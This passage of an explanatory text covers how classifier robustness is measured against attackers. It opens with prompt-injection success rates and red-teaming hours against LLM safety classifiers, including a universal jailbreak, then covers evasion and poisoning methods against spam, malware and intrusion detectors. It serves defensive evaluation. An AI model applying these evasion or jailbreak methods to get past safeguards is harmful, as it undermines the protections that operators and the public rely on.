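A result of zero successes has the same problem. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. For a single input, a $p$ as high as 1.5 per cent would still produce 200 failures in a row about one time in twenty.

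These figures also depend on which safeguards are switched on. The rate for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent with safeguards and 78.6 per cent without them. In the prompt-injection tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests that a classifier blocks, so the results apply to the product and not the model alone.

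The ranking of models can also depend on the test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, nearly three times the rate for Opus 5. In another evaluation, with extended thinking and no safeguards, Anthropic reported success rates of 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5 and 3.70 per cent against Opus 5.

Comparisons between companies are harder. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 with the safety documents of three competitors and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta's benchmark did not report repeated attempts.

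### Counting hours of red teaming

Developers also report effort as hours of red teaming, which means paying people to attack a system before criminals do. Anthropic has used this measure for classifiers that check what users ask and what the model replies, and block material that could help someone make weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic says participants in a later public contest against these first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

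*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer counts as detailed if its detail score is at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Harmless and other real traffic refused |
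|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were no stronger than the previous generation, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 independent attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. However, Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the rewards for the third system, and the classifiers did not all protect the same model.

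The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one successful attack, which took 30 hours to discover. A skilled attacker might hope to succeed in about 30 hours, but a company that hired a similar group should expect to pay for far more work per discovery.

The result depends as much on who attacks the system as on how long they spend. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Other people can then reuse the method, so the hours spent finding it are a poor guide to the effort the next attack will take.

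## How does the curve change with what the attacker knows?

A spammer who knows a filter's weights makes the most effective changes first. One who has to guess them wastes part of his budget, so the same filter has a higher curve against him. The earlier example had five spam messages with scores of 0.5, 1.8, 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6, and four changes that lower a score by 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose three spammers can make these changes. The first knows the weights. The second has estimated them from similar mail and makes the changes in the order 1.5, 0.5, 2.0, 0.8. The third knows nothing about the weights and happens to pick the worst order.

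| Messages caught at a budget of | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer knows the weights | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spammer estimates them | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Spammer picks the worst order | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The curves start at the same point because knowledge doesn't help a spammer who changes nothing, and they end at the same point only because there are four changes to choose from. If there were thousands of words to choose from, most of them useless, the uninformed spammer could make far more changes and still get little spam through.

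### What there is to know

Knowledge of the features usually matters most among the five items of knowledge in the 2014 framework. An attacker who doesn't know that a detector counts the fonts in a PDF file can't tell that adding fonts would help him. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov left out attackers with little knowledge of the features because they knew of no technique such an attacker could use.

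An attacker who has the training data can train a close copy of the classifier and see legitimate inputs that the original has learned to accept. If he knows the learning algorithm, he knows what kind of copy to train, but that is little help without data to train it on. If he knows the features and the trained parameters, he can calculate the score of any input himself and doesn't need a copy.

A numerical score helps an attacker more than only a block-or-allow decision, because it shows whether a change had any effect even when the input is still blocked.

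An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the algorithm and the parameters, while one with limited knowledge knows only some of these. An attacker with query-only access gets only feedback from the target, although he may have his own data and classifiers. Many papers call perfect knowledge "white-box" and the weaker cases "black-box", but "black-box" has no fixed meaning, so two "black-box" curves may rest on quite different assumptions. In one study discussed below, the black-box attacker knows the features but can't send queries, while in another he can send queries but may be wrong about the features.

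*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, arranges five attack scenarios by how much the attacker knows. Its reasoning is that an attacker who knows more can estimate the classifier's scores more reliably and so needs fewer changes.

### How a surrogate attack works

An attacker who doesn't have the parameters can train a surrogate classifier and plan his attack on that:

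1. He collects inputs that resemble the target's training data, such as spam and ordinary mail from his own accounts.
2. He labels them himself or, if he can send queries, submits them to the target and records its verdicts.
3. He trains the surrogate, using the target's features and learning algorithm if he knows them and his best guess if he doesn't.
4. He looks for the change that lowers the surrogate's score most within his budget.
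5. He sends the altered input to the target.

In the fourth step, the attacker does better if he uses his whole budget instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate passes the input. An input that scores −0.1 on the surrogate may well score 0.3 on the target, while one that scores −3 has a margin for error.

A designer who simulates this attacker uses the surrogate to plan each attack but measures the result on the real classifier. The result depends on which data the attacker collected, so the designer should train several surrogates, each on a different sample, and average the results.

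### The PDF experiment

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) shows curves for both levels of knowledge in the add-only experiment on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add up to 50 keywords. The targets, each at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, were a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network.

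The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier. He trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target's designer had used, and labelled them with the target's predictions. He evaded the classifiers only slightly less often than the attacker with perfect knowledge, though the paper plots the gap without giving a number for it.

The set-up favored the attacker. Biggio and colleagues drew the 100 files from the same test set as the files under attack, and a real attacker's collection would probably match the target's data less well. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, also notes that the experiment changed only the feature values and did not produce working PDF files.

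The neural network at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines, even against perfect knowledge. But its score hardly changes over large regions, so gradient descent had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps on most files. Biggio and colleagues then rewarded the search for making a file resemble legitimate ones:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\ \hat g(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i}{h}\right)$$

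Here $\hat g$ is the surrogate's score, or the target's own score if the attacker knows it. The $\mathbf{x}_i$ are $n$ legitimate files, $k$ is large when $\mathbf{x}$ is close to one of them, and $h$ sets how close. The weight $\lambda$ was either 0, which turns the reward off, or 500. The attack with the reward on succeeded much more often against the neural network but less often against the linear classifier, because there the reward drew the search away from the most direct route.

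### Attacks on a working service

Šrndić and Laskov did build working files and tested them on PDFrate, an online service that rates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score was the percentage of trees that labeled the file malicious. The classifier used 202 features, and its designers had described 135 of them.

The attack inserted dummy content into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned. This let Šrndić and Laskov set 35 features freely and increase another 33. They started from 100 malicious files already in PDFrate's training data, nearly all of which scored 100 per cent before the attack.

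They used two methods. One copied the feature values of a legitimate file, tried 30 such files, and submitted the version that scored lowest on a local classifier. The other was the gradient attack from the 2013 experiment, run on a surrogate support vector machine, since a random forest has no gradient to follow. The table gives the median PDFrate score after the better of the attacks tried in each scenario:

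| What the attacker knew | Median score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Some of the features | 34% |
| Some of the features and the learning algorithm | 37% |
| Some of the features and the training data | 29% |
| Some of the features, the algorithm and the training data | 28% |

Attackers did most of the damage knowing only some of the features, and knowing everything else lowered the median by only six more points. The score of 37 per cent is higher because Šrndić and Laskov tried only the copying method in that scenario, so it measures that method rather than the most an attacker could do with the knowledge. Learning the algorithm should not make an attacker worse off, because he could ignore it and still use the support vector machine.

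The experiment also shows that a designer has to measure results on the real classifier, because an attacker's local copy can underestimate the scores. When the attacker knew the algorithm but not the training data, his copy predicted a median score of about 18 per cent, but PDFrate returned 37 per cent. When he trained the copy on the right data, the predicted and actual scores were close, at 29 and 28 per cent.

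Each of these results is a single point on a curve, because Šrndić and Laskov did not vary how much the attacker could change. We can't tell from them whether a better-informed attacker would have needed fewer changes to get the same score, which is how the toy example suggests knowledge helps most.

### Why an attack on a copy works on the original

Researchers say that an attack transfers when it was planned on one classifier and succeeds against another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of its effect survives. The gradient $\nabla g$ lists how strongly the target's score responds to each feature, and for a linear classifier it is simply the list of weights. If effort is straight-line distance and the attacker spends a budget $\varepsilon$ on lowering the surrogate's score as fast as possible, the target's score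 falls by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2\cos\theta,\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{\nabla\hat g^{\top}\,\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla\hat g\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2}$$

The length of the target's gradient, $\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2$, measures how vulnerable the target is to any attacker. An attacker who relies on a surrogate is also limited by the angle $\theta$ between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and a smaller angle makes the surrogate a better guide. With perfect knowledge, the two gradients are the same, so $\cos\theta$ is 1.

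Suppose the target is linear with weights of 3 and 4, so that its gradient has length 5, and a malicious input scores 10:

| Weights of the surrogate | $\cos\theta$ | Effort to bring the target's score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (perfect knowledge) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 3.33 |
| 4 and −3 | 0 | Never gets there |

For linear classifiers whose features can change freely, the formula is exact and the angle is the same for every input, so the limited-knowledge curve is the perfect-knowledge curve stretched horizontally by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$. An attacker using a surrogate whose two weights are swapped needs only 4 per cent more effort, which helps explain how a copy trained on 100 files could work so well.

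The surrogate's complexity also matters. A complex classifier closely fits the quirks of its own training data, so an attack planned on it may exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier, and gave the surrogates different training data from the targets. On average, attacks planned on the simpler surrogates transferred better. For the digits, cutting the surrogates' training data to a fifth made little difference. Simpler targets had smaller gradients, which made them harder to evade than complex ones of the same type.

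Random forests show that transfer also depends on the unit of effort. On the digits, attacks planned on other classifiers beat them easily. One tree in a forest decided between eight and nine by testing whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The digit attacks changed nearly every pixel slightly, so they were likely to flip at least one test in every tree. The malware attacks could add at most 30 features, which seldom affected all the trees, and the forests were much more robust to them.

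The pattern for poisoning was somewhat different, with the best surrogates generally about as complex as the target. In some cases, an attack planned on a surrogate did more damage than one planned on the target. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution, and note that earlier work had found the same for evasion.

### Attackers who see only the verdict

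In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who could submit a malicious Android app up to 20 times and learned only whether the detector blocked it. They first trained their attack program on a surrogate detector, where it learned by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add and when to submit the result. They then ran it in the laboratory against seven types of detector with three sets of features.

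In the "matched" tests, the surrogate had the same design and features as the target but different training data. The full set of 1,764 pairings also included surrogates with the wrong design, the wrong features or data from another year. The table compares the program with an older attack, which picks code by its effect on the surrogate's score, and with random choices from the same stock of code:

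| Attack success rate within 20 queries | Matched surrogate | All pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attack program | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Older attack | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% |

Choosing at random worked more than half the time, so much of the attackers' success came from the changes they were allowed to make rather than from what they knew about the detector.

The ranking of the detectors depended on the attack. In the matched tests, the older attack beat a neural-network detector called RAMDA 64.5 per cent of the time, which made RAMDA look like the second safest of the seven. The trained program beat RAMDA 99.9 per cent of the time, more often than it beat any other detector. A designer who had drawn only the older attack's curve would have overestimated RAMDA's security because that attack was weak.

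### Keeping a deployed classifier secret

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attached file's type and send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail used the same version, so any attacker could have perfect knowledge of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a test in which researchers altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognized it, removed the file extension, and sent it through Gmail to another account they owned.

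The researchers then tested how much it would help to retrain Magika and keep the new parameters private. The attacker still knew the design and could train his own copies on similar data. With 10 bytes changed, attacks planned on one copy fooled another 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for an attacker who had the target's parameters. But when the attacker planned his changes on several copies, his success rate rose towards that of an attacker who had the parameters. The researchers measured these rates between copies they had trained themselves, not against Gmail.

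Because retraining alone gave so little protection, they developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. They report that even an attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time.

### Should a designer assume perfect knowledge?

The usual argument for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier is that secrets leak. Google published Magika's parameters, and PDFrate's training data were available for download. Even without a leak, an attacker can often make a good enough copy. Attacking through a nearly accurate copy takes only slightly more effort than using the real parameters, whereas a nearly correct cipher key won't decrypt the message.

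If the simulated attack is optimal, attackers who know less cannot do better than the perfect-knowledge curve shows. That guarantee is lost if the attack is a search that may get stuck, as happened with the neural network in the PDF experiment. A designer can partly restore it by also testing attacks planned on surrogate classifiers and keeping the most effective attack for each input.

McFadden and colleagues add a practical reason to test a classifier against an attacker with full access to it, which the defender already has. If an attacker with less access fails, the defender can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the attacker just didn't find an attack that works.

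The argument against assuming an attacker who knows this much is that few do, and a designer who makes that assumption may reject a filter that would have worked well. None of the eight spam filters tested in 2014 is usable by that standard, but a spammer working from public word counts might be far from finding the 50 words that defeat them.

A test that assumes perfect knowledge can also rank classifiers in the wrong order for the attackers they will face. The closest evidence is from Lowd and Meek's Hotmail tests, where the maximum entropy filter was harder to evade than naive Bayes for a spammer who couldn't query the filters, but easier for one who could. A perfect-knowledge test also doesn't measure the protection that secrecy provides, so it would rate the privately retrained Magika no higher than the published one, even though an attacker with a single copy succeeded far less often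 against the retrained one.

How much a filter's performance after a leak matters depends on how likely a leak is. Suppose that, at the attacker budget a designer cares about, filter A catches 80 per cent of spam while its weights are secret and 10 per cent once they are known, and filter B catches 65 and 50 per cent. If the chance of a leak is $p$, filter A catches $80-70p$ per cent on average and filter B catches $65-15p$. Filter A is better only if $p$ is below about 27 per cent, and few designers could estimate $p$ that precisely.

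Šrndić and Laskov concluded that detectors with hand-picked features can be protected only by hiding enough of those features. Their results suggest that many features would have to be hidden, since a third of PDFrate's features were undisclosed and they could not directly alter another third.

### What a designer can claim

| Type of curve | What the designer can claim | What could prove the claim too optimistic |
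|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, optimal attack | No attacker limited to these changes does better on the tested inputs | Attackers who can make other changes |
| Perfect knowledge, search that may get stuck | The classifier is at least this vulnerable to a fully informed attacker | A better search |
| Limited knowledge with a surrogate | Attackers with this knowledge, data and method do this much damage | Better data, several surrogates, or a leak |
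| Query-only access | Attackers with this method do this much damage within this number of queries | More queries, or a program that has practised elsewhere |

PDFrate's designers had tested a defence against one attack, which set a few important features to values typical of legitimate files. They added examples of that attack to the training data, and detection recovered. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this result, but against their own copying attack the retrained classifier's accuracy was below 10 per cent.

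The gap between a classifier's perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge curves shows how much of its protection depends on secrecy. Where the gap is small, as in the PDF experiment, publishing the parameters would give attackers little that they couldn't work out themselves. For the retrained Magika, the gap at 10 bytes was about 55 percentage points against an attacker who had trained one copy, but it shrank with each additional copy.

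## What have the curves shown about network intrusion detectors?

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic entering a network and raises an alarm when it sees what looks like a break-in. Attackers can evade it by disguising their traffic. Many detectors also retrain on the traffic they monitor, so an attacker can poison them by sending traffic for them to learn from. The main evasion experiments measured what it took to hide one intrusion, while the work on poisoning includes a full security evaluation curve.

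### Signatures, anomalies and byte counts

A signature detector compares traffic with a database of patterns taken from known intrusions. It can't recognize a new intrusion, and a small change to an old one may get past it. An anomaly detector builds a statistical model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic deviates too far from it. This can catch intrusions nobody has seen before, but harmless traffic can also be unusual. Biggio and colleagues note that accurate anomaly detectors often have high false alarm rates. On a network that receives 300,000 packets a day, a false positive rate of 1 per cent means 3,000 false alarms a day.

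Several of the best-known experiments use detectors that represent a packet by its byte frequencies. A packet's content is a string of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and the detector counts how often each value occurs, which gives 256 features for every packet. Web requests consist mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, while the machine code in an intrusion contains many unprintable bytes, so its counts tend to look different. But the counts ignore order, so shuffling a packet's bytes leaves all 256 features unchanged.

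### Hiding an intrusion among normal events

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied detectors that monitor programs on one computer rather than network traffic. Its target, pH, recorded a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. During training, pH stored every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards it counted the runs that were not in its database, called mismatches.

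Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of normal use of a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. The attack made 15 system calls. To hide it, an attacker has to embed the harmful calls, in the right order, in a longer sequence in which every run of six calls is already in pH's database. Many calls can serve as padding, because pH ignored a call's arguments and whether it succeeded. For example, trying to open a file that doesn't exist has no effect on the computer, but pH recorded it as an ordinary call to open a file.

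Wagner and Soto's search program found no way to hide the original attack, because normal use of the server never led to three of the attack's calls. They therefore changed the attack to add an account with full privileges to the password file, instead of opening a command prompt for the attacker. This took eight calls. The program then found a sequence of about 135 calls that included those eight and caused no mismatches, so no alarm threshold, however strict, would have caught it.

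Adding calls takes an attacker almost no effort, so the number of added calls would be a poor measure of his effort. The main work was writing the search program and using it for a few hours. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the database but did not build a working attack.

### Making packets look normal

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to network packets. It targeted PAYL, an anomaly detector that stores the average frequency of each byte value and how much that frequency normally varies. PAYL scores a packet by adding up its deviations from these averages, giving more weight to bytes whose frequency is usually stable.

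The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker takes over a computer that already communicates with the target, records some normal packets, and builds his own copy of PAYL's profile.
2. He replaces each byte value in his code with one that is common in normal traffic, matching the most frequent values in the code to the most frequent ones in the traffic.
3. He pads the packet with further bytes until its frequencies are close to normal.
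4. He includes a short decoder that removes the padding and restores the original code on the target computer.

The amount of padding depends on the most overused byte value. If value $i$ has frequency $f_i$ in normal traffic and $\hat f_i$ in the substituted code, a perfect match requires code of length $L$ to grow to

$$L' = L\,\max_i \frac{\hat f_i}{f_i}$$

Suppose the code is 500 bytes long and one byte value makes up 12 per cent of it, or 60 bytes, but only 4 per cent of normal traffic. The packet must then be 1,500 bytes long for those 60 bytes to make up 4 per cent of it.

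The attacker also had to match the packet's length, because PAYL kept a separate profile for each length and flagged unusual lengths. Fogla and colleagues chose three common lengths. They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, about 4.4 million packets, and let the attacker learn from a fifteenth day. By their stopping rule, the attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets of a given length to learn the byte frequencies.

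They hid a real attack on Windows Media Services, with 558 bytes of code, and split it over several packets to leave more room for padding. The table gives the number of packets it took to keep every packet's score below PAYL's threshold, when each packet had its own substitution table:

| PAYL's false positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
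| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry is the minimum effort needed to evade the detector with this one attack and method. The bottom rows are the realistic ones, because a 10 per cent false-positive rate would have produced about 31,000 false alarms a day on the department's traffic, compared with about 310 at 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, PAYL would have caught every version of the attack disguised with CLET, an older tool that padded packets without substituting bytes, but the blended attack got past PAYL in a single long packet.

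Even 17 packets added little to the attacker's work. The attack succeeded only if the server received about 10 kilobytes of data, and every entry in the table is below that total. The attacker would otherwise have filled the difference with normal packets.

Fogla and colleagues also tested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, which captures some of their order. Matching every pair by substitution is NP-complete, but an approximate match was good enough. The pair version gave higher scores to both the blended packets and normal packets, so it needed a higher threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, one packet of 1,460 bytes still got through.

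They suggested that the detector count pairs of bytes separated by a secret, randomly chosen gap, so that the attacker doesn't know which frequencies to match. Their preliminary results indicated that such a detector could model normal traffic accurately, but they did not measure how much harder it would be to evade.

For blending, the attacker needs to know which statistics the detector uses and to have a sample of normal traffic. He doesn't need to calculate gradients, which *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes as impractical for outsiders.

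### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Normal traffic changes, so an anomaly detector needs fresh training data. Nobody can check millions of packets by hand, so operators generally assume that whatever the network received was normal, perhaps after a signature detector has removed known intrusions. An attacker can exploit this assumption by sending harmless packets that resemble an intrusion he plans for later.

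Biggio and colleagues drew a security evaluation curve for this attack, measuring effort as the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns only from normal packets and raises an alarm when a new packet differs too much from them. It used the same 256 byte counts as PAYL. They trained it on 20,000 legitimate packets that a web server received on one day, and tested it on 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 packets from real intrusions.

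The simulated attacker knew the features and the type of detector, but not its training data or parameters. He added packets with exactly the same byte counts as the test intrusions. Biggio and colleagues copied these counts without building any packets. A real attacker could build such packets by shuffling the bytes of his planned intrusion. The shuffled packets would no longer work as an intrusion, and a signature detector would probably miss them.

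They raised the attacker's share $p$ from 0 to 50 per cent, on the grounds that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the traffic. The legitimate packets stayed in the training set, so a share of $p$ required $20{,}000\,p/(1-p)$ poisoned ones:

| Attacker's share of the training data | Poisoned packets |
|---|---|
| 1% | 202 |
| 10% | 2,222 |
| 30% | 8,571 |
| 50% | 20,000 |

They tested two settings of a parameter, $\gamma$ (gamma), that controls how close two packets must be to count as similar. Without an attack, AUC10% was slightly higher at 0.5 than at 0.01. With poisoning, performance at 0.5 dropped suddenly and fell below the other detector's when the attacker's share was only about 1 per cent. At 0.01, performance hardly changed until the share passed 30 per cent, and then declined only slightly.

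### Why 200 packets were enough

The detector scores a packet $\mathbf{x}$ by its similarity to the training packets $\mathbf{x}_i$:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2}$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, and a packet passes if its score $s(\mathbf{x})$ is high enough. For two packets a distance of 3 apart, the exponential term is 0.91 when $\gamma$ is 0.01 but only 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. At the higher setting, each training packet affects the scores of only nearby packets, so the boundary between normal and anomalous bends around single training points. A poisoned packet can then make a small region around the planned intrusion count as normal.

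Biggio and colleagues drew the poisoned packets at random from the 205 intrusions, with repeats allowed. At a share of 1 per cent they drew 202 packets, and a draw of that size includes about 63 per cent of the intrusions at least once, so most of the test intrusions had an exact match in the training data. This advantage is fair because a real attacker knows what he is going to send later.

With a $\gamma$ of 0.01, each training packet affects the score over a wide area. The legitimate packets lie close together and raise one another's scores, while the few poisoned packets far from them do little to make the area around them look normal.

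Biggio and colleagues conclude that a designer should accept slightly lower accuracy and choose 0.01, unless an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1 per cent of the training data. It seems hard to rule out an attacker doing so here. The server received about 340,000 packets a day, so at an even rate the 20,000 training packets would have arrived in less than an hour and a half, and an attacker would have needed to send about 200 packets in that time to reach 1 per cent.

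Biggio and colleagues chose just two settings, 0.01 and 0.5, to make their point, so the experiment doesn't show whether a value between them would have been better than either. AUC10% is also less suitable for packets than for spam. It averages over false positive rates of up to 10 per cent, which on this server would mean up to 34,000 false alarms a day, so the curve is a poor guide to performance at the rates an operator could accept.

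The dictionary attack by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, which made SpamBayes block wanted mail, also used only about 1 per cent of the training messages. Networks limit packet length, so an attacker can't put as much into a packet as into one of those emails. The share of packets is therefore a fairer measure of the attacker's effort than the share of emails.

### Poisoning a model of a whole network

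Some anomaly detectors measure the total traffic on each link of a large network, without examining individual packets. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for instance from day to night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this variation. The detector subtracts these patterns from the current traffic and raises an alarm if too much is left over, as happens when someone floods a target with traffic to put it out of service.

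The attacker can prepare for such a flood by sending chaff, or useless extra traffic, along the same route while the detector is training. PCA fits the largest variations in traffic, so its normal patterns shift to include some of the chaff. Suppose a flood adds 10 units of traffic at a right angle to the normal patterns, and the alarm threshold is 5. All 10 units are left over, so the detector raises an alarm. If chaff has tilted the patterns until the angle is only 20 degrees, the remainder is $10\sin 20^\circ$, or about 3.4, and the detector raises no alarm.

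According to *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), chaff from a single compromised site can make such a flood up to six times as likely to evade detection. This compares two points, and its importance depends on the detector's miss rate before the attack. A sixfold increase would raise a miss rate of 2 per cent to 12 per cent, or one of 15 per cent to 90 per cent. Including more patterns in the model did not help.

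*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates poisoning attacks on this kind of detector and develops a defence. The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a robust method designed to be less affected by a limited amount of extreme data.

### How far can a poisoner move a detector?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives the answer mathematically for a simpler detector. This detector averages the feature values of its $n$ training points and passes any input within a distance $r$ of that average, so the normal region is a ball. The ball's centre moves a little each time the detector learns from a new input.

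The attacker wants to move the ball until it contains his intrusion. The detector learns only from inputs it accepts, so he sends harmless ones just inside the edge of the ball, on the side facing the intrusion. Kloft and Laskov proved that this is the best he can do when the detector keeps all its data or updates its average by a fixed fraction each time. They assumed that he knows the current state of the detector throughout. If he supplies all the new data, the distance he moves the centre, measured in radii, depends on how much the detector remembers:

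| What the detector remembers | Shift after $i$ attack inputs | Inputs needed for 1 radius, if $n$ = 1,000 | Inputs needed for 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | At most $\ln(1+i/n)$ | At least 1,718 | At least 19,086 |
| A fixed number of inputs, $n$ | $i/n$ | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If a detector keeps all its past inputs, its centre becomes harder to move as its history grows, but it also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. If it stores a fixed number of inputs, every attack input moves the centre by the same amount. Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that discards the stored input most similar to the new one, to keep its data varied. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack inputs, and with many features it grew faster than in the table.

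Kloft and Laskov tested that version on real web requests, with 250 training requests, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and one intrusion from each of 20 classes. The attacker never needed to send more than about 88 requests, or 35 per cent of the training set, to get an intrusion through, and the detector missed at least one intrusion without any poisoning. Kloft and Laskov created requests with the right features by joining pieces of real ones, which can make the new requests conspicuously long. They plotted how far the centre had moved when each intrusion got through, not the share of intrusions detected.

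An attacker who supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data is much more limited, because ordinary traffic keeps pulling the centre back. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, the attacker's inputs push it outwards by $\nu/n$ per new input on average, and the ordinary ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. These balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

With a share of 5 per cent, the attacker can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long he continues. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with a share of 20 per cent and to a full radius with a share of 50 per cent. A curve plotted against the number of attack inputs would therefore level off, and a designer could conclude that the detector is secure when the attacker's share was merely low.

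In the test on web requests, the centre moved about half as fast as $i/n$, so the most difficult intrusion required a shift of roughly 0.18 radii. By this formula, an attacker would need to supply about 15 per cent of the traffic to move the centre that far. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to a detector that updates its average differently.

The limit also assumes that the detector goes on learning from all ordinary traffic. In practice, as the ball moves, some ordinary inputs fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker makes faster progress. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores an earlier version of the detector and pauses learning when the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The average shift then stays below

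$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With an attacker's share of 5 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent on false positives, this is 0.063 radii, slightly more than 0.053. But the proof assumes that the average of ordinary traffic never changes, although such changes are the reason for retraining the detector. If ordinary traffic drifted towards the intrusion, the centre would follow it, and the attacker would have less distance to cover.

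## How should curves be used to choose between classifiers?

If two classifiers have the same false positive rate and one has a higher curve at every level of attacker effort, that one is the better choice. But curves often cross, as those of the two one-class support vector machines did when an attacker supplied about 1 per cent of the training data. The better choice then depends on how much effort attackers will make.

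Here are two invented spam filters, each tested on 100 spam messages:

| Words the spammer may change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A catches | 98 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter B catches | 90 | 75 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 35 | 30 |

Filter A is better against spammers who change up to three words, and filter B against those who change four or more.

### Reducing a curve to one number

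A designer can summarize each filter's curve with one of several single numbers, but the ranking of the filters depends on which number is used. One option is the breakpoint, the smallest budget at which the curve has fallen by at least half of its total drop.

| Summary | Filter A | Filter B | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages caught at a budget of 2 | 90 | 60 | A |
| Messages caught at a budget of 5 | 0 | 35 | B |
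| Median minimum evasion cost | 4 | 3 | A |
| Breakpoint | 4 | 2 | A |
| First budget at which it catches nothing | 5 | above 6 | B |
| Average caught over budgets 0 to 4 | 70.6 | 62.6 | A |
| Average caught over budgets 0 to 6 | 50.4 | 54.0 | B |

Researchers who study image classifiers most often summarize a curve by its value at one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* looked at 22 papers on these classifiers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described this as standard practice.

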